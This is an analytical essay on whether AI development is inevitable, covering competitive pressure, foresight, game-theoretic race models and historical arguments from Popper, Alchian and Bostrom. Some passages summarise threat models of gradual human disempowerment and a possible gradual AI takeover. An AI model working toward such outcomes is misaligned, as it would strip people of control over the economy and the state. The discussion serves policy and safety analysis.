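# Is AI Development Inevitable? Competitive Pressure, Foresight and Uncertainty

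## The argument that AI cannot be prevented, and the foresight it assumes

To call a technology inevitable is to claim that people will develop it whatever anyone now chooses to do. People have long made this claim about thinking machines. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces its modern form to Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, who argued in 1983 that machines were bound to change humanity beyond recognition, even though nobody could yet predict how. In a 1993 paper for NASA, Vinge supported the claim by arguing that people would stop at nothing to build such machines, because the gain from building them first would be so large.

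*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) says that most critics of a ban on artificial superintelligence (ASI) now appeal to this kind of competition. ASI is an AI system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all economically relevant domains. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a prohibition on developing it. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, replied that a country stopping alone would give China an enormous advantage. As evidence, it cited the chief executive of Alibaba, who had announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than 53 billion dollars of investment.

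Few people have put the claim as strongly as the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that works on automating jobs. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, by banning one technology or pushing another, and the water reaches the same valley floor a little later. Their subject is the full automation of human work, not superintelligence as such, but the reasoning would carry over to any technology with the same properties. (They also have a stake in the matter: the essay ends with a job advertisement.) They do not number their premises. In order, the argument runs roughly like this:

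1. The technology is feasible. A machine can in principle perform any task that a person can, and once the prerequisites of an invention exist, somebody soon makes it.
2. It gives quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages to those who adopt it, and nothing else gives the same advantages.
3. Competing firms and states will see this.
4. Efforts to prevent such a technology can delay it and cannot stop it.

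So full automation will come, and the only choice left is whether to hasten it or wait for others to.

The three authors support the premise about feasibility with the many cases of inventors who reached the same result independently, and with a recent example of their own. They infer from the chip maker NVIDIA's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 existed only from about 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. Their argument depends more on the premise about advantage. Countries could turn away from nuclear power, they say, because coal, gas and dams do the same job for nearly the same price. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts against proliferation. The authors also argue that human cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone an advantage, so a worldwide halt of one generation is weak evidence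 that a technology can be prevented.

This move may protect the argument too well, because whenever a society gives up a technology, a defender can say that its advantages came too slowly or were too small. A historian can check that claim for nuclear weapons, since the results are known. But classing AI systems that do not exist yet as technologies that nobody can resist is itself a forecast.

### Whose foresight, and of what

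The argument might assume foresight by the competitors, by the person making it, or both. Actors' foresight is what the competitors know in advance about a technology, and it is perfect when nothing about the technology is uncertain to them. Forecaster's foresight is what the person making the argument knows about the future. One party can have foresight that the other lacks. A biologist can predict that bacteria will become resistant to an overused antibiotic, although the bacteria foresee nothing. A company with unpublished results may know things about next year's models that no outside forecaster does.

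Barnett and his co-authors claim a great deal of foresight as forecasters, but it is less clear how much they ascribe to the actors. They devote one sentence to the premise that competitors will see the advantage, writing that companies that recognise the coming automation will be better placed, while the rest will struggle or have to adapt. The second half of that sentence makes the premise unnecessary. If firms that don't foresee automation lose out anyway, selection favours the competitors that happen to adopt what works, whether or not they knew it would work.

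Arguments for a race between states are usually more explicit about the foresight they assume. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) identifies two assumptions behind the case for an American race to ASI. The first is that ASI gives its first owner a decisive military advantage, and the second is that states are rational and well informed about this. The second is an assumption about foresight, since a government unaware of what ASI could do would have no particular motive to race for it.

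Roussel and colleagues model two rival states and give a separate variable to each of four things the states might not know.

Feasibility is whether and when anyone can build the technology. For ASI, the model includes a term for technological uncertainty, because researchers disagree about how to build it and cannot be sure that it is possible.

Value is the advantage that the technology gives the winner over everyone else. In the model, it ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the winner takes everything.

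Danger is the harm the technology may do, including to its owner. Roussel and colleagues set the value of a safe win at 1 and allow the harm from an uncontrolled ASI to exceed 1, so a state can rationally prefer losing the race to winning it with an ASI it cannot control.

The fourth unknown is who would win. In the model this depends on the gap in capability between a frontrunner and a laggard.

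The premises of the Mechanize argument cover feasibility and value, but not danger. Mechanize holds separately that the benefits of automating all jobs will likely far exceed the costs. The omission of danger matters for the argument's logic as well as its ethics. If competitors came to believe that the technology would ruin its owner, it would no longer offer them an "advantage", and the premise about advantage would fail.

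The four premises also don't assume that anyone wins. A firm or country that declines to adopt a useful machine can fall behind even without a winner, and this pressure to adopt is weaker and more ordinary than a race to be first. Scott Alexander, in *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, asks who won the races for electricity, the car and the computer. Some inventors got rich, but the balance of power hardly changed, and every developed country now has all three. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or did not, whereas a country with slightly worse stealth bombers still has bombers. Writing before GPT-5 existed, Alexander concluded that AI calls for a race only if there is a sharp threshold beyond which a system improves itself so fast that a rival six months behind cannot catch up. Whether such a threshold exists is among the most disputed questions about AI, so anyone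 who moves from "countries will want AI" to "countries must get it first" has added a large forecast.

An example from Katzke and Futerman shows how much the decision to build can depend on such forecasts. Suppose the United States is about to build ASI and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it, with human survival at stake. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build ASI, and it regards Chinese dominance as no better than loss of control. A government that puts its own survival first will then build, since 10 is less than 20. If the first estimate were 25 per cent and everything else stayed the same, that government would hold back. Nobody knows how to measure either probability well enough to tell these two cases apart.

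### What "inevitable" can cover

People who agree that AI is inevitable may be agreeing to quite different things. The most consequential difference is about dates. Borretti (2026), in *On Inevitability*, points out that the bare word ranges over the whole future, and over a long enough future almost anything happens, human extinction included. It does not follow that we might as well have it today, any more than the certainty of death is a reason to die this afternoon. Borretti proposes to speak of "n-inevitable" instead, where n is a number of years. "AGI is inevitable within 5 years and ASI within 10" is at least a claim that somebody can argue with. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people across the whole range of cognitive tasks.)

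Borretti thinks the dated claim is false, mainly because frontier AI is so concentrated. He counts effectively two leading companies, both in one city, which spend hundreds of billions of dollars for slight progress and share a small pool of people who keep changing employers. This count is too low because it leaves out Google. Still, an activity that so few organisations can afford is easier to stop than one that anybody could do in a basement.

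Specifying dates removes some of the disagreement with Mechanize. Barnett and colleagues concede that societies can delay or regulate a technology, and they give no date for full automation beyond "the long run". Someone could accept their whole argument and also hold that ASI is not inevitable within ten years, or within fifty. The remaining dispute is over how long a delay can last and whether it is worth having. Their argument still depends partly on timing, though. Their answer about cloning assumes that its advantages would be slow to arrive, so their case for AI requires faster ones.

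The claim is also ambiguous about how much detail is inevitable. In Smithsonian Magazine's *Wired Founder Kevin Kelly On the Technologies That Will Dominate Our Future*, an interview about his book *The Inevitable*, Kelly also compares technology to water in a valley, where a single raindrop's path is unpredictable but its general direction is down. "Telephones were inevitable, but the iPhone was not," he says, and he thinks people have a lot of choice about the specifics. Barnett and colleagues leave less open. They call the choice between tools that assist workers and agents that replace them a false one, because they think agents will outcompete tools. On Kelly's view, that choice might be one of the specifics that remain open. Borretti makes a related complaint that the historical trends said to lead to ASI lead equally well to uploaded minds or enhanced humans, even though these futures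 exclude one another.

People who expect AI to transform society also differ in how confident they are. Fisher and Severini call them "transformationalists" and divide them into strong ones, such as Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who hold that the transformation is certain, and weak ones, who hold that it is likely. Fisher and Severini's example of a weak transformationalist is the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In 2009 he made the transformation conditional on current trends in technology continuing and on superintelligence being technically possible, neither of which anyone can guarantee in advance.

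Fisher and Severini argue that even the weak position needs a lot of justification. Its proponents must argue that intelligence without a biological body is possible and that we could recognise it, that history will continue to work much as it has, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. The strong position requires certainty about all of these. This difference matters in practice because someone who thinks ASI is 90 per cent likely can still ask what would lower that figure to 60, while someone who thinks it is certain has no reason to ask.

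### Competitive pressure in two small games

Competitive pressure is the loss that a firm or state expects, or suffers, when it holds back and its rivals do not. Whether this pressure makes a race unavoidable is a question for game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its central idea is the equilibrium, a set of choices in which no side can gain by changing only its own. Roussel and colleagues illustrate it with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would each rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, so the theory shows which outcomes would be stable but not which one the friends will reach.

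In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe the game that advocates of racing seem to have in mind, but reject it as a picture of AI. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to both racing. Higher numbers are better, and only their order matters.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
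|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 4 |
| A races | A 4, B 0 | A 2, B 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so the only equilibrium is for both to race. Each then gets 2, although each would get 3 if both held back.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to ASI is instead a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. Each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and to race if the other races. The table uses their numbers. In the cells where one side races and the other holds back, the payoffs are assigned in the only way that fits their description.

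| Trust dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A 10, B 10 | A 0, B 2 |
| A races | A 2, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

In this game, the payoff for racing against a rival who holds back is 2 instead of 10, on the grounds that even a lone racer risks a war with the rival, loss of control over its own system, and a concentration of power that could end democracy at home. The game has two equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing. A state that wants the better outcome, mutual restraint, has to believe that the other side wants it too.

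The games differ sharply in what each side has to know about the other. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B holding back. In the trust dilemma, A's expected payoff is 10*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from racing. Holding back is better when *p* exceeds 1/9, about 11 per cent. If mutual restraint were worth only 3 instead of 10, *p* would have to exceed one half. These numbers are only illustrative, but in general, the more two sides stand to gain from joint restraint, the less trust they need. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states could keep to a treaty on ASI even if their means of checking on each other were far from perfect.

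In the prisoner's dilemma the same sum gives 3*p* for holding back and 2 + 2*p* for racing, and racing comes out ahead for every possible *p*. A has no use for a forecast of B's behaviour. This is why the prisoner's dilemma is so attractive to people who think a race unavoidable. Yet A must still know that it is playing this game, and what separates the two tables is whether racing alone beats joint restraint. That depends on how valuable and how dangerous the technology is, so uncertainty that seemed to drop out of the prisoner's dilemma comes back in the choice of table. (By the lights of Barnett and colleagues there may be no dilemma at all, since they think a world in which everyone automates is better than one in which nobody does.)

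Borretti's reply to the argument about China also depends on a hopeful claim about actors' foresight, in this case that they can foresee the danger. Borretti argues that if people in the West can understand that ASI would be catastrophic, so can people in China, and that both have a selfish reason to cooperate.

### Two rival theses

Competitive pressure is defined as the loss that a competitor expects or suffers. An expected loss affects a competitor through its beliefs about the future, while a loss it suffers affects it whatever anyone believed. This distinction leads to two accounts of AI development.

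On the first account, competition is enough, and firms and states need no foresight. They try many things, often for bad reasons. Those that happen to find profitable automation grow, and the rest copy them or shrink, until the technology is everywhere without anyone having planned it. To predict this, a forecaster needs to know only that better automation is possible and profitable, not who will build what or when. Uncertainty may even add to the pressure, because a government that cannot rule out a rival's breakthrough may fund its own programme as insurance.

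Anyone who calls AI inevitable relies on foresight that nobody has. Competitive selection can only favour systems that exist, and the systems in dispute do not exist yet. Someone has to spend enormous sums on the strength of a forecast before any advantage shows. If enough people doubted the forecast, the money would go elsewhere. Fisher and Severini suspect that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed that it was. Selection also requires survivors, and an accident with ASI might leave none. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* adds that uncertainty about AI's capabilities is likely to persist, and that this uncertainty makes a bid for global dominance risky enough to push states towards cooperation.

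Much of the disagreement is about whether firms could reach full automation through many small steps that each earn back their cost. If so, they would not need to look further ahead than the next product. But if some step required an investment, or carried a danger, too large for anyone to accept without a view of what would follow, then whether firms continued would depend on what people believed about the future.

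## Whether competition needs foresight: the conceptual arguments

Karl Popper, the Austrian-born philosopher of science, thought he could prove that nobody has the foresight to call any course of history inevitable. His target in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) was "historicism", his name for theories, Marxism above all, that claim to have found laws of historical development and use them to foretell what comes next. The preface sets out his refutation in five steps:

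1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So no scientific theory of historical development can serve as a basis for historical prediction.
5. So historicism has set itself an impossible aim, and it collapses.

The argument depends almost entirely on step 2. Popper's short defence of it is that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog essay on the preface, illustrates this with the internet. Anyone who had a clear idea in 1957 of how the internet would work would already have made the discovery, so it would have been part of the knowledge of 1957. Popper granted that this is not a proof. In *The Open Universe* (1982), he argued at greater length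 that no predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. Roughly, the predictor could not finish calculating a result before the result arrived. Popper applied the same reasoning to societies of predictors.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the short defence is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later but do not know now, then nobody knows any of it now, but that does not show how much of it there will be or that it will matter. Similarly, a professor who says that students cannot know the answers to questions they cannot answer has not shown that the exam contains any such questions. The objection seems right, though its practical effect is small. The article also says that unforeseen discoveries can be expected to influence history, and denies only that logic alone can establish this.

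A more useful limit on step 2 comes from an example that Mises Wire mentions in passing. At the beginning of the twentieth century, some people predicted television without understanding how to make a television set. In the same way, someone can predict that people will someday build ASI without knowing how they will do it. Predicting when they will build it, what it will cost and whether its owner can control it requires knowing a good deal about the method, because all of these depend on how it is built. So Popper's argument weakens the detailed forecasts in the AI debate more than the vague ones.

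Popper said that he ruled out predicting historical developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence them. Economists could still predict that certain developments will take place under certain conditions. One such prediction is "If a machine can do an accountant's work for a tenth of the cost, most firms will use it." Popper's argument does rule out claiming to be certain that somebody will have built that machine by 2035, but a forecaster may still give it a probability based on how often similar efforts have succeeded. The Mechanize argument has conditional premises of the kind Popper allowed, but its conclusion is unconditional.

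Long trends cannot supply the missing certainty, even though technology has been growing more complex for thousands of years. Popper distinguished laws, which hold everywhere, from trends, which last only as long as the conditions that produce them. Those conditions can change. Farnam Street, a website about reasoning and decisions, argues that it is easy to find confirmations of a trend towards greater technological complexity but much harder to show that the trend is a law. Human history is also a single process, so we have no other cases to show us how it will develop, just as someone who had watched only one caterpillar would have no grounds to expect a butterfly.

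The philosopher Herbert Marcuse, who reviewed the book in *Historical Laws* (1959), took the unpredictability of science to be its main argument. He replied that the growth of knowledge is itself historically conditioned. Governments and firms decide which questions to pay for, and questions that receive a lot of funding for a long time are answered more often than those that receive none. This suggests that somebody who understands the pressures on researchers could predict the direction of their work better than the answers they will find.

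### Selection in place of foresight

Defenders of the inevitability claim can accept nearly all of Popper's argument and reply that it doesn't undermine their claim, because nobody has to foresee an invention if competition rewards whoever stumbles on it.

The economist Armen Alchian worked out this idea in "Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory" (1950). Economists then usually assumed that firms maximise profit. Alchian pointed out that under uncertainty each choice leads to a range of possible profits, and the ranges for different choices overlap. A manager cannot choose the option with the highest profit, because no option has one definite profit in advance. Alchian proposed starting from survival instead. Firms that make a profit stay in business and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their managers were thinking, and the profit may come from careful planning or from luck.

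Alchian illustrated this with travellers who set out from Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so every traveller still moving after a day is on that road, though nobody chose it for the petrol. An observer who knows where the stations are can predict which road the survivors will be on and how the traffic would shift if the stations moved, but not which travellers will get through. Alchian also added imitation and trial and error. Firms copy the visible habits of successful firms, often without knowing which habit produced the success, and some of their copying mistakes turn out to be improvements.

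Alchian's argument removes almost all need for foresight by the actors, but the forecaster still has to know which choices selection will favour. For an existing technology this is usually easy, because firms that use it are visibly doing better. Nobody has yet seen a firm or a country with ASI do better or worse than its neighbours. A forecaster who says that selection will favour ASI is therefore making a prediction about ASI itself, and so faces Popper's problem again.

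The political scientist Allan Dafoe, who now works at Google DeepMind, applied a similar mechanism to whole societies in "On Technological Determinism" (2015). Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Scholars of technology mostly use the term as an accusation. Dafoe thought the view needed a mechanism, and proposed military and economic competition. Societies with more effective combinations of tools and institutions grow richer, win wars or attract imitators, while others shrink, lose or change. Over time, competition limits which arrangements can survive, much as if technology had a direction of its own.

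On this account, people make real choices about technology, and those choices matter most at the scale of a single place over a short time. Dafoe held that determinist and constructivist findings (constructivists emphasise how social groups shape technology) can both be valid, depending mainly on the scale of the analysis. For example, a historian of one laboratory sees accidents and arguments, while a historian of a continent over three centuries sees armies with guns replacing armies without them. The mechanism is also weaker where there is less competition, so a society with no dangerous neighbours can keep an inefficient arrangement for a long time.

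Dafoe's mechanism explains the spread of a technology better than its first appearance. Alex Roland, a historian of military technology, separates the two with a metaphor that Jedlička (2026) takes up in *Why do we need social singularity?* An invention opens a door, and people decide whether to go through it. Competition strongly affects the decision to adopt a technology, because people can see rivals who have already adopted it. It affects the separate decision to invent mainly through what people expect the technology to do.

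Bostrom made a broader claim, which also covers invention, in "The Future of Humanity" (2009). His technological completion conjecture is that if scientific and technological development does not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. The conjecture is about capabilities, such as cheap flight or reading genes, and does not specify which machines will provide them or when. Bostrom allowed that research policy could bring some capabilities earlier and others later.

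The conjecture applies only if research in general continues. A nuclear war that ended science would make it irrelevant without making it false. A worldwide ban on ASI alone is a harder case, because other research would continue and the condition would still hold. Bostrom recognised that the conjecture would be false if research continued but people never developed some possible technology, as would happen under a permanent ban. The conjecture therefore depends partly on no such ban lasting forever. Bostrom still thought the order of inventions mattered. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he argued for slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them, which would be pointless if only the final list of capabilities counted.

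Bagg, a political theorist, thinks some version of the Darwinian claim about culture is quite likely true, but denies that social scientists must therefore change their practice very much. Similarly, one can accept that selection operates among firms and states without knowing whether it operates fast enough, or on enough cases, to determine what happens with AI in the next twenty years.

### Who pays for the first attempt

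In biology, selection has many variants to act on, because mutations take almost no resources to produce and a population of bacteria produces enormous numbers of them. A frontier AI project, by contrast, is very expensive, and someone has to fund it before anyone knows the result.

Alchian noticed a related problem with trial and error. It leads a firm to the best position only if the firm can tell whether each trial improved matters, and only if every step along the way is an improvement. A firm whose results must get worse for a long time before they get better may go bankrupt first, however large the eventual gain. AI developers face this problem if the last stage of development costs far more than earlier systems can earn. Someone then has to fund the losses because they believe the last stage will repay them.

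This belief need not be correct, or even common. Suppose a project costs 100 billion dollars, returns 500 billion if it works and returns nothing if it fails. An investor who goes by expected value will fund it if she thinks the chance of success is above 20 per cent. Suppose also that the evidence is so thin that opinions vary widely, and each possible funder has an independent 10 per cent chance of being that optimistic. The chance that at least one funder pays is then 19 per cent with two possible funders and about 88 per cent with 20.

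Uncertainty makes development more likely in the case with 20 funders, because the most hopeful one can go ahead even if most of the others think the project foolish. It makes development less likely when only one or two organisations can afford the project, since there may be no enthusiast among them. Real funders are not independent, because they read the same news and copy one another. This makes the outcome more extreme, since they all tend to fund projects in the same years and hold back in the same years.

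Expectations can also be self-fulfilling. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humanity might lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state without AI suddenly seizing power. Much of the paper's account relies on selection alone. Companies that insist on strict human oversight become uncompetitive, and those who resist the pressure are replaced by those who don't. But one mechanism, anticipatory disinvestment, depends on forecasts. Firms and individuals who expect machines to take over a task stop training people to do it and put the money into AI. The supply of skilled people then falls, which makes automation more necessary than it would have been.

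Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, complains that scenarios of this kind contain only feedback that makes things worse, and leave out the opposition that people may organise when they expect a harmful change. He compares the effect of expectations to a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. He uses the term "social singularity" for a break in social life that people cause because they expect advanced AI, possibly before anyone has built it.

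The criticism is fair about what the models leave out, but it gives no reason to think that opposition will win. Kulveit and colleagues discuss why it might not. Companies that profit from AI can use their money to influence the state and public opinion, which might otherwise restrain them. Still, the two papers together suggest that predicting AI's inevitability can affect whether it gets built, since the prediction may attract investment but may also lead voters to support a ban.

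Selection also does not reliably eliminate dangerous technologies. If a technology quickly harms only its adopters, competitors who abstained will survive and the technology will die out. If the harm comes only after many years of profit, selection will favour the technology in the meantime, and there may be no abstainers left by then. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a danger of this slower kind. If the harm falls on everyone at once, adopters and abstainers fail together, so abstaining gives no advantage.

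A technology that ruins its adopter will not spread by selection. A selection argument for ASI therefore has to assume that ASI is survivable, at least long enough to reward those who build it, and competition alone does not establish this. There is also little reason to hope that competition will discourage reckless development, because selection acts only after an attempt has been made. Preventing the attempt requires someone who sees the danger beforehand.

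### What a constant yearly chance implies

A small calculation shows how much "inevitable eventually" and "inevitable within ten years" can differ. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real technology.

Suppose that in every year in which nobody has yet developed a technology, there is a 3 per cent chance that somebody will. The chance that nobody develops it within *n* years is 0.97ⁿ, so the chance that somebody does is 1 − 0.97ⁿ. This is about 26 per cent for 10 years, 78 per cent for 50 and 95 per cent for 100, and it approaches 100 per cent as the number of years grows.

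Someone who believes these numbers may reasonably call the technology inevitable in the long run, but should also put the odds against its arrival within ten years at nearly three to one. Both judgments assume the same facts about competition. The near-certainty comes entirely from the length of time, and a yearly chance of 1 per cent would also produce it, only later.

The calculation also depends on the chance staying the same whatever anyone does. The table shows what happens when policy can change it.

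| Yearly chance of development | Within 10 years | Within 50 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% throughout | 26% | 78% | 95% |
| 1% throughout | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| Zero for 20 years, then 3% | 0% | 60% | 91% |
| 3% at first, falling by a tenth of itself each year | 18% | 26% | 26% |

A halt of 20 years that then lapses hardly affects the total chance over a century, as Mechanize would expect, though it matters a great deal to people alive during the halt. In the last row, restraint improves slightly each year, and the total chance never rises above about 26 per cent, even over an unlimited future. So a technology with a chance above zero every year is inevitable only if the yearly chances don't shrink too fast.

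The yearly chance could instead grow. Computing power gets cheaper and researchers build on earlier results, so the chance in the tenth year may be much higher than in the first. A technology could then become nearly inevitable within ten years, and someone who assumed a constant 3 per cent would badly underestimate its likelihood. Only the record of forecasts can show how well people have foreseen the actual pace of AI. It may also be impossible to build the technology at all. Someone who gives that a probability of 20 per cent cannot put the probability of eventual development above 80 per cent.

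The usual argument from competition is that one developer's restraint makes no difference. The example shows that this argument is strong when there are many developers and much weaker when there are two. Suppose ten independent groups each have a yearly chance of 0.3 per cent, for a total of about 3 per cent. If one group stops, the chance of development within 50 years falls only from 78 to 74 per cent. If the same total is divided equally between two groups and one stops, the 50-year chance falls to 53 per cent. This assumes that the remaining group's yearly chance stays the same, but the group might hire the other's staff and speed up, or slow down because it has no competitor. The strength of the argument therefore depends on whether Borretti is right that frontier AI is highly concentrated.

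### Whether history converges

In a reply to Mechanize, Ilija Lichkovski disputes the claim that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it chooses. He argues that influence over history follows a power law, with a few people and moments having most of the influence. His main example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in September 1983 judged a warning of five incoming American missiles to be a false alarm and declined to report it. If Petrov had followed the protocol, a nuclear war could have started. Lichkovski thinks that many such moments, added up over centuries, make technological history diverge.

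He accepts that technologies have prerequisites, as the modern processor needed the transistor, but denies that prerequisites settle the outcome. Printers in China used movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but it had less effect there because Chinese writing needed thousands of characters and the Latin alphabet only a few dozen. A colleague of Lichkovski's answered that this example supports the other side, since movable type did spread where conditions suited it, and digital typography now handles both scripts with ease. On the colleague's view, the accidents affected how long this took.

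If Petrov had reported the missiles and war had followed, development might have ceased and Bostrom's condition might have failed. The example is therefore an important objection to any unconditional claim of inevitability. It does not show that two civilisations that both survive would develop different technologies, so it supports less than Lichkovski wants.

A total can also be predictable when the individuals in it are not. Insurers can predict fairly well how many people will die next year without knowing which ones. One stubborn manager changes little when thousands of firms are trying thousands of small improvements. But if three or four organisations each make one enormous attempt, a single decision can change the date by years, and perhaps the kind of system that results. Lichkovski's argument is therefore strongest for the expensive projects on which selection works worst.

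Jan Kulveit, the lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, replied separately to Mechanize in his own name. He conceded that humanity is not currently a very coordinated agent, but said that its ability to act deliberately as a whole might grow, and that a civilisation with that ability could choose which of the possible technologies to develop. In practice he expects a contest between people who build tools for coordination and people who build technology that disempowers humanity. Kulveit also quoted a 2023 comment in which Barnett called a gradual takeover by AI somewhat likely and very bad. Barnett had given it less than an even chance, partly because people could use AI to predict it and ask how to prevent it. He answered Kulveit that his views have changed, though less than Kulveit inferred, and that he objects mainly to a violent takeover.

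Barnett's earlier reason for hope was foresight, and that reason has not obviously weakened since. If AI makes it easier to forecast dangers or to verify that a rival is keeping an agreement, the yearly chance of a dangerous development could fall, as in the last row of the table. But AI could also make concealment and propaganda easier, and Kulveit's own paper warns that states might use it to make coordination among citizens harder. The argument therefore shows that improvement is possible, but not that it is likely.

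Popper's argument helps him because methods of coordination are part of human knowledge too, and we cannot say today which treaties, inspection techniques or institutions people will devise. Anyone who calls a technology inevitable is predicting that none of these will ever be good enough to stop it. Mechanize supports that prediction by citing the failure of past efforts, but those failures are evidence about the methods people had at the time. They justify a low estimate of the chance of success, especially for the next few years, but not an estimate of zero.

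Keller is the most sympathetic of the critics, and *Water Above the Ocean* accepts a good deal of technological determinism. Keller thinks that a society's way of producing things substantially predicts its character. Rice, for instance, needs shared irrigation and encourages larger groups, while wheat suits the family farm. But Keller disputes Mechanize's image of humanity as a stream that must reach the valley floor, observing that some water is in clouds and mountain lakes, and that some ice has stayed frozen for over a million years. Similarly, the Amish still exist and Thailand still has a king.

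These examples are weak evidence about inevitability, because the claim is that *somebody* will develop the technology. The Amish declined the car but did not stop anyone else from building it. A small group can often opt out of a technology while protected by a larger society that uses it.

Keller's comparison with the end of the British Empire is better. On this view, Britain was bound to lose its colonies because a small country could not pay for a distant empire forever. But America fought for its independence, Canada and Australia gained theirs slowly, and the partition of India displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. Anyone who said in 1900 that Indian independence was inevitable would have been right, but that prediction would not have helped with the most important decisions, which were about how it should happen. Economists call this path dependence, meaning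 that the route affects the outcome even when every route leads to something with the same name, such as independence.

Keller does not want the United States to stop AI development alone, and takes into account the lives that would be lost to delay, for example by keeping self-driving cars off the roads. Keller argues that anyone who speeds AI up gives society less time to prepare, and should defend that choice instead of presenting it as inevitable. Mechanize could accept every historical claim in the essay and still expect full automation in the long run. But it could not then treat the date as a minor detail, because the time people have to prepare is one of the things they can still change under competition.

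## Race models in which nobody knows who is ahead or who would win

A formal model can hold competitors' motives fixed and change only what they know, which no historian can do with a real race. In the models below, each rival wants to be first to develop a dangerous technology and can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The models differ in whether rivals know their own strength, each other's strength, and how much luck will matter.

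### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the model that the others extend. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise, so only the winner's precautions matter. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

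A team can gain at most one point by dropping every precaution. If µ is 10, most teams differ in skill by more than one point, so dropping precautions rarely changes who wins. If µ is 0.5, a team that takes no precautions always beats one that takes them all.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, both know these figures, and enmity is total. The weaker team can drop all its precautions and score 1.2. To stay ahead, the stronger team has to cut its safety to 0.3, which leaves a 70 per cent chance of disaster. With a lead of 1 or more, it could have been completely safe and still won.

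Armstrong and colleagues worked out the equilibrium when no team knows any team's capability, even its own, when each team knows only its own, and when every team knows every team's. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas, for a few cases with two teams.

| Two teams | No capability known | Each knows its own | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total enmity (*e* = 1), µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
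| Moderate enmity (*e* = 0.5), µ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Moderate enmity (*e* = 0.5), µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when the teams are ignorant. In the first column, if one of *n* ignorant teams cuts its safety, *s*, by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and each extra win is worth *s* × *e* to it. The cut also raises the risk of disaster in the one case in *n* where the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance when *s* = µ/(*e* × *n*). Two teams with µ = 2 and total enmity therefore take full precautions, while five such teams would run a 60 per cent risk.

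A team that learns only its own capability may find that it is weak and that taking risks is its best chance of winning. But a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, which quickly becomes unlikely as µ grows. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the danger comes from close races, in which the leader cuts its precautions because it sees the runner-up just behind. As µ grows, close races become rare more slowly than races in which every team is weak, so full information is usually the most dangerous condition. Armstrong and colleagues point out an exception, shown in the last row. When enmity is low and skill matters little, knowing everyone's capability is safer than knowing only one's own.

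They thought AI research at the time was close to the ignorant condition. Organisations knew how much money and how many people they had, but not how hard AI was to build or which approach would lead to it, so they could not tell how capable they were of building it.

The model's most important feature for the inevitability claim is its assumption that every team enters the race and one of them always builds the AI. Even in the cells with no risk, where the teams take full precautions, the winner still builds it. The model can therefore show what makes a race more or less dangerous, but not whether a race is inevitable.

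### When luck also decides

In that model, the team with the highest score always wins, but in actual research a weaker team sometimes finds the answer first. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) adds this kind of luck to a race between two states. It keeps nearly everything else the same, including the trade-off between safety and performance and the three information conditions.

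They add decisiveness, *m*, which is how surely a small lead in performance turns into winning the race. If a state leads by *d*, its chance of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−*m* × *d*)). With a lead of 0.1, that chance is 52 per cent when *m* is 1, 65 per cent when *m* is 6 and 88 per cent when *m* is 20. When *m* is 0, each state has a 50 per cent chance whatever anyone does. As *m* grows without limit, the model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues.

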